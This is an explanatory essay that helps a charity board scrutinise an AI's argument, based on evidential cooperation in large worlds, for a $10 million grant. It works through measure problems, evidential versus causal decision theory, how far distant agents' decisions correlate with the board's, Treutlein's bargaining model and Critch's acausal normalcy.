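If there are infinitely many counterparts, it isn't obvious what "a quarter of them" means, because the share depends on the order of counting. When the whole numbers are listed in their usual order, about half of any long stretch is even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of any long stretch is even. Cosmologists call a rule for counting in such cases a measure.

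In ordinary infinite space, the natural rule is to count everyone inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. Eternal inflation has no equally natural rule, because new regions appear at an ever-increasing rate and the result depends on where one cuts off the count. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) describes the resulting problems. Under some rules, universes a second younger than ours vastly outnumber those of our age, while under others, most observers are products of random fluctuations, with no real past.

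*Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) reports that physicists have proposed dozens of measures, most of which give different predictions. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) finds that the few that meet basic standards of consistency are unacceptable for other reasons. By contrast, *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, though it also describes the problem as not fully solved. Janssen (2026) still calls it unsolved in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*.

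The choice of weighting rule could easily affect the foundation. Suppose 40 percent of counterparts in young civilizations care about landscapes and science, but only 10 percent of those in old civilizations do. The overall share is 25 percent if the rule weights young and old equally, and near 40 percent if it heavily favors young regions, even though the civilizations themselves are the same in both cases.

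An infinite universe also makes totals hard to compare. If infinitely many counterparts each relieve some suffering, the total relief is infinite, and it stays infinite if half of them stop. Step 8 compares totals, so if the universe is infinite, the AI has to restate the step in terms of amounts per counterpart or per region. Treutlein avoids the issue by assuming a large but finite number of agents.

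### Where the one quarter comes from

Calculating the bargain requires one number from all this, the probability that another relevant agent holds a given set of values. Treutlein writes it as *p*(*t*′ | *t*), the probability an agent of type *t* should assign to any other agent being of type *t*′. A type covers both an agent's values and its circumstances.

Once the population is large, whether the board gains depends on how many agents hold other values and could help it, compared with how many share its values and would be making the same sacrifice. If the board knows that ratio, it doesn't need to know whether counterparts arise once per galaxy or once per trillion galaxies.

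The AI gives a probability of one quarter to the value system that prizes landscapes and science, which leaves three quarters for opponents of suffering like the board. It took the figure from an illustration in Treutlein's paper, where two invented types start with equal weight. The caption describes the quarter as the probability that another player has the *same* type, but the notation and a companion graph indicate that it means the other type. Treutlein picked the number to show how gains shrink when agents expect to find fewer of the other type, not to estimate how common any value system is in the universe.

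The AI could try to defend one quarter another way, by treating the board as a random sample of one from a population of agents it knows nothing about. Suppose there are only two value systems, and every possible split between them was equally likely beforehand. Finding that the board opposes suffering then lowers the probability that the next agent holds the other values from one half to one third. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives more weight to lopsided splits and yields exactly one quarter. One quarter is therefore a reasonable expression of ignorance, but so is one third, and both assume that the board is a typical member of a population nobody has seen.

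To do better, the AI would have to know several things:

- **Which agents count.** They must reason as the board does, care about what happens in our part of the universe and be able to relieve suffering in theirs. Values in that group may differ a lot from those of civilizations in general.
- **How to count them**, if there are infinitely many.
- **Where one value system ends and another begins.** Landscapes and science are separate interests, and an agent who loves one may be indifferent to the other.
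- **What the figure already includes.** Treutlein shows that doubts about whether others reason similarly can go into the same probability. If the AI has done this, it shouldn't discount for those doubts again at step 5. If it hasn't, it must do so somewhere.

Nobody has data on the first item, and no expert can currently supply the second for eternal inflation. The board should therefore ask the AI to redo its calculation with a range of values instead of one. Treutlein does this for the two invented types, using values from one half down to zero, where no trading partners exist. If the AI's recommendation of $10 million holds only for values near one quarter, the board has no reason to accept that amount.

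## Checking that distant decisions are correlated with ours

Suppose the board grants that the counterparts exist, but one member objects that nothing the foundation does can reach them. She is questioning step 6, which says that a correlation without causation should count in the decision at all. Another member asks why an alien would decide the way a charity's board does. He is questioning steps 4 and 5, which are about how much correlation there is, and with whom. If the AI answers him by explaining Newcomb's problem, it addresses step 6 instead of his question. Even a follower of EDT can think that the correlation is too weak to matter, or that it holds with the wrong agents.

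### Whether correlation should count

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1,000 and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. On EDT, a player who takes only the closed box should expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and one who takes both should expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000. On CDT, the million is there with some probability *q* that the player's choice can't change, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in expectation than taking only the closed box, whatever *q* is.

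Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the whole difference between EDT and CDT to the probability each uses to weigh outcomes. If *K* is a fact that an act *A* can't affect, such as the contents of the box, an EDT agent uses Pr(*K* | *A*), the probability of *K* given that she performs *A*, and a CDT agent uses plain Pr(*K*). The board can't affect what its counterparts do, so under EDT it should use one probability of concessions elsewhere if it approves the grant and another if it refuses, while under CDT it should use the same probability for both.

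In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to leave richer than people who take both. This is the oldest argument for EDT, known as "Why ain'cha rich?" Defenders of CDT reply that we should compare players who face the same boxes. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, players who take both boxes leave with more than those who take only the opaque one. On this view, one-boxers tend to leave richer only because their opaque box is more often full.

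The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case that is harder for CDT. A player must choose between two bets on the claim that the past state of the world caused her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays better either way, and nobody can change the past, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, the claim is almost certainly false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, the claim is almost certainly true and she wins $1. Some defenders of CDT have amended the theory to deal with this case, and philosophers also dispute whether the player faces a genuine decision.

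EDT has awkward cases too. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a medical condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Most people agree that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. EDT seems to advise against it, because smoking would be bad news about her health. The standard reply is that she has already learned the bad news from her urge to smoke, so she learns nothing more from smoking. In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis complained more generally that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" because it recommends an irrational policy of managing the news.

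Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Functional decision theory also favors taking one box, on the grounds that the prediction depends on the same decision procedure that the player is now running. That isn't managing the news. They therefore offer a new case, which goes like this:

- Captors flip a fair coin in private. If it lands tails, they will torture John.
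- John first sits through two rounds in a cell, and loses his memory of each round afterwards. In each round a light flashes. It is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails, and with 10 percent probability if it landed heads.
- Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. He is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red.
- John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

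If John doesn't pay, he should think that torture is 90 percent likely. If he pays, he is the sort of person who pays, so he may have rigged this flash himself in the earlier round, and the red light is weaker evidence. In the version Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, the probability falls to about 86.7 percent. (The lights in that version also differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when two experiences could be indistinguishable.) An EDT agent who cares little about a dollar will therefore pay. Yet the coin has already landed, and people who pay get tortured exactly as often as people who don't, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT in this case.

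I&L's case is a strong objection to EDT as a general theory, but it leaves room for step 6.

 The coin is not an agent and did not reason its way to tails, whereas the counterparts supposedly reason as the board does. Functional decision theory gives the sensible verdict in both places: don't pay the captors, do cooperate with a copy. A board could give up EDT because of John and still accept step 6 on those other grounds. The price comes at steps 4 and 5. Functional decision theory has no clear formal statement, so nobody can say with confidence whether it recommends cooperating with agents who are merely similar. (Defenders of EDT could also add a rule that an agent must still favor an act on learning that she has chosen it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would plausibly change the verdict on John, but they distrust such rules because they sometimes forbid every option.)

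Expert opinion can't settle step 6. In the PhilPapers survey that Oesterheld reports, about half of the philosophers endorsed neither answer to Newcomb's problem. The specialists leaned toward taking two boxes, so a board that deferred to them would lean against step 6. But the survey question is only a rough guide to this step, because people can take one box without accepting EDT.

The AI may respond to this disagreement with the evidentialist's wager. According to this argument, far more is at stake if EDT is right than if CDT is right, because under EDT the board's choice is evidence about an enormous number of other choices. The board should therefore follow EDT even if it has only a small credence in it. The argument requires a common scale for comparing stakes across the two theories, and even defenders of ECL are uneasy about relying on the wager when someone is almost certain of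 CDT. The wager also only gives more weight to whatever EDT recommends, and EDT recommends keeping the $10 million if the board's choice is evidence mainly about agents who share its values.

### How alike the agents have to be

An exact copy of the board, reading an identical proposal, must make the same decision. But it also has the same values, so the two have nothing to trade. ECL requires less similar agents, who want different things and may share little with the board except a style of reasoning.

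Small differences between agents may be enough to break the correlation. In a 2023 essay that he says may not reflect his current views, Jim Buhler argued that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in much the same way, and have met compatible evidence. He thought people are so messy that a change of mood, or a different person presenting the argument, could break the link, perhaps even between one person's decisions before and after lunch.

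Buhler treats links as all or nothing, for simplicity. If they come in degrees, weak links to a great many agents can add up, but it matters whether the links are independent. Suppose there are a billion counterparts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being linked to the board's choice. If the links are independent, the board can be nearly certain that about a million counterparts are linked to it. If either all the links exist or none do, there is a 99.9 percent chance that its choice is evidence about nobody. The expected number of linked counterparts is a million in both cases. Defenders of ECL consider the second case unlikely, except for someone who is very confident in CDT. Even with independent links, though, agents who reason alike will tend to make the same mistakes, so if the board has accepted a bad argument, its counterparts probably have too.

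The vote must also provide evidence beyond what the board already has. The smoker could infer from her urge to smoke most of what she would have learned from smoking. Similarly, the board learns something about its counterparts from finding the AI's argument attractive, before anyone votes. Step 4 requires concessions elsewhere to be more probable given approval than given refusal, even after the board has taken everything else into account. A statistic showing that similar boards usually vote alike wouldn't establish that. The counterparts' knowledge matters too. A distant superintelligence that already knows how the board will vote can't regard its own choice as evidence about the vote, so it has no reason of this kind to help.

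It is also unclear what a counterpart's matching choice would be, since the counterpart has no vote on wild landscapes. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests describing the choice more abstractly, as whether to follow a procedure that looks for a joint policy from which every participant expects to gain. Agents in very different situations could all face that choice. He also lists problems, including a three-player game in which two players do better by cooperating at the expense of the third. Other defenders of ECL propose a simple commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. A critic can reply that an agent who later faces a concrete choice makes it with what she knows by then, so her choice is evidence about others in that situation, not about everyone who once considered the commitment. This reply has some force against the foundation's AI, because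 the AI has asked for a vote on a particular grant.

Many counterparts may be AIs, and it isn't obvious that human decisions are much evidence about theirs. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden thinks the case for correlation is weaker than for evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and the decisions they face are probably less like ours. His *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* leaves misaligned AIs (those whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended) out of its main estimate, though he finds it plausible that he would change his mind on reflection. However, if few evolved creatures follow EDT and many AIs do, the decisions of a person who follows it might correlate more with those of the average AI than with those of the average alien.

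In the foundation's case, an AI wrote the argument and people will vote on it. If the counterparts are AIs that act alone, the decision most like theirs may be the AI's recommendation, not the board's vote. The AI has already made that recommendation, so any evidence it provides about the counterparts will remain whether or not the board approves.

### An estimate with nothing to check it against

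Suppose two AIs can read each other's code, but neither can work out in time what the other will do. One notices that the two programs are structured similarly and becomes more confident that they will choose alike. The correlation it then acts on is a feature of its own beliefs, because if it knew what each program would do, it would have no correlation left to estimate.

Facts mostly can't correct wrong beliefs about how distant decisions correlate with ours, though they eventually do so on most subjects. An agent estimates what others will do if it cooperates and what they will do if it defects, but it then does only one of these things, so the other estimate can't be tested. It is a bit like asking whether a famous theorem would still hold if the second digit of pi were 9, which no calculation can answer. Two reasoners could therefore agree about all of physics and every provable theorem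 and still disagree about how their choices are correlated.

Such disagreements can prevent cooperation without anyone noticing. Suppose Alice considers committing to cooperate but decides against it because she predicts that Bob would respond badly, whereas Bob would have predicted that he'd reciprocate. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested and any mistake can persist. Talking may not help, because each would interpret the other's words using the same untested habits of thought that produced their predictions. Very capable agents may come to share those habits because cooperation is so beneficial, but that is an open question.

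Some estimates are still better than others. Anyone who denies that two identical programs with identical inputs will choose alike has made an error. But the less alike the agents are, the more freedom there is in choosing an estimate, and ECL needs estimates for agents that are less alike. If one AI tells the board that the correlation is one in 1,000 and another says one in a million, both might have calculated correctly and considered all the facts.

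### Agents who share the board's values

DiGiovanni suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. If he is right, this would weaken the AI's case even if the board accepted everything up to this point. He applies the objection to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

Buhler gives a similar argument, though he considers DiGiovanni's version better. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, the usual explanation is common ancestry, and only occasionally have unrelated species converged. Buhler likewise expects linked decisions to come mostly from shared genes, experiences or mental architecture, which also shape what an agent values. So if a distant agent decides as the board does, that is a reason to think it shares the board's values.

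In Hofstadter's game, a cooperating player gives up $5, and even a tiny correlation makes cooperating worthwhile if there are enough other players. But in a large universe, the board's approval is also evidence that other opponents of suffering are giving up their own $10 million. Those losses grow with the population just as the gains do, so adding more agents doesn't make up for a weak correlation.

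Finnveden illustrates this with Alice, who wants paperclips, and Bob, who wants staples. Alice can make six staples for the price of one paperclip. Bob can make either item at the same cost. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If they were the only two agents, no deal would be worth it for both. But suppose there are vast and equal numbers of each kind, and that each agent's choice also shifts those who share its values by 20 points. For each paperclip that Alice's kind gives up, Bob's kind must then supply more than two for Alice to gain, and fewer than three for Bob to gain. So a deal exists. The general condition is

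(*c*AB / *c*AA) × (*c*BA / *c*BB) × (*g*B / *l*A) × (*g*A / *l*B) > 1

Here *c*AB is how much Alice thinks her choice shifts the choice of an agent of Bob's kind, *c*AA is how much she thinks it shifts the choice of another agent of her own kind, and *c*BA and *c*BB are Bob's equivalents. The last two fractions are what each side gains per unit that the other gives up. In the example, the product is ½ × ½ × 6 × 1 = 1.5. If the correlations between the two kinds were half as strong, it would be 0.375, and no terms would be acceptable to both sides.

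Only the ratios between the correlations matter, so the result would be the same if all four were a hundred times weaker. Buhler's point about lunch therefore does little to weaken the argument by itself, since the link between agents with the same values is fragile too. His point about shared origins is a stronger objection because it lowers one correlation relative to the other. The numbers of agents also cancel out, because the terms of the deal can make up for a lopsided population, but the numbers matter again once someone proposes a fixed sum such as $10 million.

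Finnveden gives the main reply to objections like DiGiovanni's, which is that the argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever one's values are, so a decision to act on it should be evidence about everyone who considers it. At least on Earth, some people who focus on preventing suffering and some who focus on creating good lives have thought about ECL in similar ways. Finnveden also gives the counter-argument that a choice may be evidence mostly about agents who are especially similar, and that shared values may be part of that similarity. The dispute is about broad classes of agents, since a small amount of evidence about a much larger group outweighs exact duplicates.

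Finnveden concludes, with much uncertainty, that his decisions give him at least 10 percent as much evidence about what people with other values will decide as about what people with his own values will decide. Elsewhere he calls himself "pretty clueless" about this ratio for distant civilizations and guesses one third. He points to a blog post on wagers for other views, but a reader objected that its wager concerns agents who aren't exact copies, and such agents could still share one's values.

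These guesses come from someone who has thought about the problem for a long time, and they are probably better than a board's own. Still, the reply works only to the extent that the board approves the grant *because of* the argument. If some members vote yes because they are fond of wilderness, the vote is evidence that agents elsewhere fund things they already like, but much weaker evidence that agents who don't care about suffering will pay to relieve it.

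### Questions for the AI

The board can find out what the AI's estimate of a correlation depends on, even though it can't measure the correlation itself. It should ask for the estimate before discussing the size of the grant, and preferably also ask a separate AI that doesn't know what the estimate is for.

| Question | What the board can check |
|---|---|
| Does step 6 depend on EDT? If so, should John pay his captors? | Whether the AI applies one theory throughout. Which theory is right remains a matter of argument. |
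| Which choice is the evidence: this grant, a general policy, or your recommendation? | Whether steps 4, 5 and 7 all use the same answer. |
| What would our vote add to what we already know about ourselves? | Whether the AI compares approval with refusal, and doesn't just cite how alike the agents are. |
| Are the links to different counterparts independent? | The arithmetic under each assumption, but not which assumption is true. |
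| How strongly are we correlated with agents who share our values, and with agents who don't? | Whether there are two figures. The figures themselves have nothing to check them against. |
| At what ratio between those figures would you withdraw the proposal? | The whole calculation, which any competent person can repeat. |
| Do counterparts need to make the same estimates about us? | Whether the AI has included their side of the condition, or only the board's. |

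Researchers could gather some evidence on the ratio on Earth. They could show the same cooperative argument to people with different aims, ask each to give something up for a cause they don't share, and see whether people with the same aims decide more alike than people with different ones. A large gap would support DiGiovanni, while a small one would somewhat support the AI's argument. However, the participants would all belong to one species, and most would have grown up with similar ideas.

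## Checking the terms of the bargain

The board may accept that the counterparts exist and that its vote is evidence about all of them, including those with other values. It can still ask why the grant should be $10 million and not $1 million or $30 million. Step 7 is supposed to answer that. Anyone with a spreadsheet can redo the sums, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions made before the calculation.

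### When a compromise pays

Treutlein treats each distant civilization as a player of a certain type (its values and circumstances). The model is additive, meaning that an agent's total is the sum of what every player, itself included, does for its values. An agent of type *t* can then expect

*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*)

Here *n* is the number of players, *u*(*t*′, *t*) is the good that one player of type *t*′ does, as judged by type *t*, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is, as before, the probability, according to type *t*, that another player is of type *t*′. Σ means "add this up over all types, including *t* itself". The part before the plus sign is what the agent does for its own values, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else.

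With a billion players, the part before the plus sign is negligible. Odd as it sounds, the suffering that the board's own $10 million would relieve hardly affects the total. The money matters as evidence of what other opponents of suffering do with theirs. A compromise therefore benefits type *t* when

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *gain*(*t*′) > *p*(*t* | *t*) × *loss*

This time Σ covers only the other types. The *gain* from type *t*′ is how much more one of its players does for *t*'s values under the compromise than without it, and the *loss* is how much less a player of type *t* does for its own values. (The summary at the front of Treutlein's paper prints the gain the wrong way round. A later version in the same paper is correct, so a board whose AI quotes the formula should check which one it copied.)

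Additivity excludes some moral views, such as caring about average happiness across the universe. The model also assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for the various types and know that they do, which Treutlein calls unrealistic. He says he meant the work mainly as a contribution to theory, not a model to apply, though it might help with rough simulations. An AI that uses the model to calculate a dollar figure goes further than he did.

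### Where the $10 million comes from

The following example is invented, but it uses Treutlein's model. There are only two value systems, the board's and one centered on landscapes and science. Every agent has the same budget. Spending a share *s* of it on a cause achieves √*s*, as judged by those who care about that cause, so returns diminish. The agents' choices are fully correlated, so if the board gives a share *x* of its budget to the other side's values, every agent does the equivalent.

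Let *p* be the probability that another agent holds the other values. On average, the board can expect each agent to contribute

(1 − *p*) × √(1 − *x*) + *p* × √*x*

to the relief of suffering. The agents who share the board's values keep 1 − *x* of their budgets for it, and the agents with the other values give it *x*.

With the AI's figure of one quarter for *p*, the board expects 0.75 if nobody compromises. If everyone gives 10 percent, it expects 0.75 × 0.949 + 0.25 × 0.316, or about 0.791, which is 5.4 percent more. The best share is *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is 10 percent here. This formula agrees with Treutlein's result for square-root returns, and a board member can confirm it without calculus by trying a few values. Ten percent of $100 million is $10 million, which matches the AI's figure.

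The deal works because a tenth of a budget achieves 0.316 on a cause that had nothing, but only 0.051 on a cause that already has the other nine tenths.

| Probability that another agent holds the other values | Best share, square-root returns | Gain over no compromise | Best share, logarithmic returns | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/3 | 20% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
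| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls much faster than *p* does. Lowering *p* from one quarter to one tenth divides it by 2.5 but divides the gain by about nine. Treutlein discusses this as the "double decrease". When fewer agents hold the other values, the board has fewer potential helpers, and each helper gives less because it faces the same calculation and sees fewer potential helpers on its own side. One third would express ignorance about *p* as well as one quarter does, and it would double the grant to $20 million.

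The effect is weaker with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. A little money spent on a neglected cause then does a great deal of good. The best share is *p*, so an agent who sees fewer partners reduces its giving only in proportion. The gains in the table assume a budget a billion times the smallest useful amount, one of two sizes that Treutlein tries. With a budget a hundred times that amount, the gain when *p* is one quarter is 17 percent instead of 30.

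If returns are logarithmic, the AI should have asked for $25 million. If they don't diminish at all, it should have asked for nothing, because each dollar moved to the other side's cause would buy as much there as it would have bought here, and the other side has fewer agents to reciprocate. The foundation has some evidence of how returns diminish in its own programs, but none for returns elsewhere.

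The example also doesn't match the foundation's situation, because Treutlein's players are whole civilizations and the foundation is one donor among many in ours. If the square-root rule applies to everyone's spending together, someone gave the first dollar for landscapes long ago. At a *p* of one quarter, and assuming that counterparts are in the mirror-image position, the board should then give to landscapes and science only if they receive less than one ninth of what the relief of suffering receives. Whether they do depends on what one counts, since governments spend heavily on basic science but also on medicine. The board's accountant could at least look into this, because it is a question about budgets on Earth.

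### What the symmetry hides

Evidential reasoning alone doesn't pick out 10 percent. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a *dependency equilibrium*, in which each agent's choice is the best available given what that choice indicates about the others. He proves that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves everyone at least as well off as when all pursue their own values. In the square-root example at one quarter, every equal share from zero to 36 percent meets this condition.

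Ten percent stands out only because the two sides are symmetric, so the same share suits both. Even their beliefs are symmetric. The board thinks that three quarters of agents oppose suffering, while the landscape lovers think that three quarters of agents love landscapes. These estimates can differ without contradiction because each side treats its own values as evidence about everyone else's.

But suppose both sides agree that three quarters of agents oppose suffering. The board's *p* is still one quarter. Now no single share is best for both sides, and they need a rule for dividing the gains.

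The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product when the parties' gains over having no deal are multiplied together. Given some technical assumptions, it is the only rule that leaves no mutual gains unclaimed, treats the parties alike, and gives the same answer whatever units each party uses for its utility and even if someone removes options the parties weren't going to choose.

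Its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, makes each party's gain proportional to the most that party could have gained. The rationale is that a party with better prospects should gain more. The table applies both rules to the case where the two parties agree about who is in the majority. The top row is Treutlein's example, and the other rows use the same setup with a different rule.

| Rule | Share of every budget that goes to landscapes and science | Board's gain | Other side's gain |
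|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, weighted by how common each type is | 15% | 23% | 55% |
| Nash, both types weighted equally | 23% | 17% | 92% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 29% | 13% | 114% |

The board's contribution is now $15 million, $23 million or $29 million, depending on the row of the table, although the returns and the one quarter are the same in each. The board still gains because the lovers of landscapes would be giving most of their budgets to the relief of suffering. A competent reviewer could confirm every number in the table without learning which row to use.

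Treutlein favors the Nash solution, partly because of how the rules treat parties who share a goal. Suppose three players are dividing a surplus and two of them want the same thing. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky the pair gets half of the surplus between them, whereas under Nash they get two thirds, as they would if their goals were distinct. He also thinks distant agents are more likely to arrive at the Nash solution, because it is simple and follows from plausible conditions. As evidence, he cites Google Scholar searches that returned more than ten times as many papers for it as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though he admits that Nash's fame and head start may explain this. The searches are reasonable evidence about economists on Earth, but distant agents may not share their preferences.

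The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that compromises necessarily reflect each party's power, however unappealing that may be to a board member who prefers an equal split because it seems fair. Nobody knows how much power the counterparts have.

Oesterheld suggested instead putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximizing the sum. One way is to give every party's utilities the same variance, so that nobody counts for more just by using bigger numbers. Treutlein shows that agents must all maximize the same weighted sum to avoid wasting possible gains. But he objects to choosing the weights by rescaling, because someone can end up worse off than without a deal. In his example, two players both get 0 if each pursues its own values. Their utilities already have equal variance, and the largest sum comes from an outcome that gives one player −1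 and the other 3. The player who gets −1 has no reason to take part. If the foundation's AI used a common scale, the board should ask whether every party still gains, and by how much.

### What happens without a deal

Both bargaining rules measure gains relative to a *disagreement point*, the outcome for each party if there is no compromise. In ordinary negotiations, people can often tell what would happen if they walked out. Counterparts never negotiate, so someone has to decide what "no compromise" means for them.

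Treutlein gives a small game in which this decision changes the terms. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player looks after itself | Column player carries out a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Row player looks after itself** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If "no deal" means that both look after themselves, each starts from 3. The Nash solution is then for both to cooperate and get 4, which makes the product of their gains 1 × 1.

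If "no deal" instead means that the column player carries out its threat, the row player starts from −3 and the column player from 2. Mutual cooperation would give a product of 7 × 2 = 14, but a mixture of outcomes worth 2.5 to the row player and 4.75 to the column player gives 5.5 × 2.75, or about 15.1, so the mixture is the new solution. The row player gets less than the 3 it would have had if the two had left each other alone.

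Nash argued for using threats as the disagreement point. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, where nobody can make one, and thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion anyway. He still lists the disagreement point as an open problem. The board could at least ask the AI what it assumed counterparts would do without a compromise. If the AI assumed anything worse for the board than counterparts pursuing their own goals, it has included something like a threat, and the board should have it redo the calculation.

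### Groups that would do better alone

A deal that benefits everyone can still fail if some of the parties could do better by leaving the rest out. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 without a deal. Two of them can help each other a lot, and both can also help the third, who can do little for either. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by dealing only with each other. They would also do better on their own than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which again gives the largest gain to the player who contributes least.

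The AI's proposal could have this problem. According to step 3, some counterparts love landscapes or science and some can relieve suffering with few resources, but they needn't be the same counterparts. ECL allows for that. However, if those who love landscapes mostly live where there is little suffering to relieve, and can't do much for anyone else either, the other parties would do better to leave them out. The board would then have no reason to pay for landscapes, though it might still have a reason to pay for science.

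A deal can also hurt the players it excludes. Suppose three players get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. The first two could switch to a project they both value and get 8 each, but this would cut the third player's payoff to 5. The third won't accept less than 15, and the other two won't accept less than 8, but no available outcome satisfies all three.

Treutlein concludes that "everyone pursues their own goals" may be the wrong disagreement point. He proposes one that assumes the other players will make whatever efficient deals suit them, without threats. He proves that, with this disagreement point and additive utilities, at least one outcome is stable, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by leaving. How to choose among stable outcomes remains an open question. Under the new disagreement point, the third player in the last example accepts less than it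 would have had if nobody had thought of cooperating. The board cannot tell whether it is in that player's position.

### Whether ordinary norms are easier to check

Since the terms are this hard to settle, a check that doesn't need them would be useful, and *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) offers something like one. In the usual story about acausal trade, two civilizations strike a private bargain. One makes beautiful paperclips because the other likes them, and the other gives some animals happy lives in return. Critch thinks that catering to a single partner's tastes is inefficient, and that a civilization does better to work out what a great many civilizations would value or tolerate and do that, so that all of them have reason to reciprocate at once.

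Critch expects the result to look familiar. The best candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home, or a planet's consent before visiting it. Nonviolence, honesty and charity are also candidates. On this view, moral philosophers have long been reasoning in roughly the right way, by asking what anyone who reflected on the question would endorse.

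*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch's 2026 follow-up, turns this into a hypothetical test. Every civilization is asked whether some behavior is good or bad, and all of them try to give the most common answer. If there is a short, easily recognized argument that a norm helps civilizations survive and cooperate, and no comparable argument for its opposite, most should settle on that norm. Critch argues that "stealing is bad" and "mutually beneficial trade is good" both pass. The claim is only about how civilizations would answer, and they might recognize a norm without following it.

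A board could apply this test without knowing any game theory, but it might easily get the wrong answer. In Critch's own example, people guessing where to meet a stranger in Paris supposedly choose the Eiffel Tower. A Parisian replied that the square in front of Notre-Dame had come to mind first, and that an AI model suggested the tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined a civilization of countless AI agents that all serve one goal and routinely shut each other down to reuse the resources, where "stealing" might never come up as a moral question. A reviewer of the earlier essay wrote that most civilizations might, for some reason unknown to us, hate logarithmic spirals. Another commenter on Critch's post asked why norms that evolved among neighbors would extend to civilizations that can never affect one another, and Critch answered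 that the distinction between causal and acausal dealings will probably turn out not to matter morally.

Even if Critch is right, the test can't replace step 7. The board can't tell from "mutually beneficial trade is good" whether a particular trade is beneficial or how much to give up for it. The test is better at ruling out proposals. If an AI proposed to deceive donors or break a contract for the sake of distant civilizations, the board could refuse because widely shared norms forbid it, but it would presumably have refused anyway. The proposals that pass most easily are ones the board could approve for ordinary moral reasons, without an acausal argument.

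For the foundation, this reasoning may count against the grant. Paying for landscapes because some distant agents like them is closer to the paperclip trade than to following a widely shared norm. Relieving suffering is more plausibly such a norm. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* recalled a survey of encyclopedia articles on moral philosophies, none of which seemed to object to reducing suffering except in special cases such as retribution. The commenter tentatively guessed that the most cooperative thing to do is to reduce suffering wherever this doesn't conflict with other values. If so, the foundation's existing programs may already be close to what a compromise would require.

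Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates how much such goods can matter with a case in which a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of the shared good, and hardly values anyone else's simulations, so without an agreement they all choose the simulations. But if all million choose the shared good, each person gives up 1,000 units of value and gets a million. An AI that recommends spending resources on the other side's special interests should explain why it didn't choose goods that both sides already want.

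Simple resolutions offer a middle course between a precise bargain and a general norm. Finnveden suggests that agents in different situations could resolve, for example, to be more inclined to help other value systems, or to avoid doing them great harm. Such a resolution has a clearer equivalent for a distant agent than a vote on a particular grant does. It doesn't specify an amount either, but that may matter less than it seems to. In the square-root example, if every agent gave 1 percent instead of 10, the board would contribute $1 million and still gain 2.8 percent, more than half of the full 5.4.

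## Combining the steps into one verdict

Suppose each of the ten steps goes to a reviewer, and every reviewer is 90 percent confident that their step is true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. For the whole argument to be 90 percent likely, each step would have to be about 99 percent likely.

Independence is a strong assumption, and ten steps can each be 90 percent likely without it. Perhaps there is a 90 percent chance that the AI got every step right and a 10 percent chance that it got every step wrong. Then each step is 90 percent likely, and so is the whole argument. Or perhaps exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each step is still 90 percent likely, but the argument is certainly unsound. So the ten scores alone are compatible with any verdict from 0 to 90 percent.

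The correct rule, whether or not the steps are independent, is to score each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

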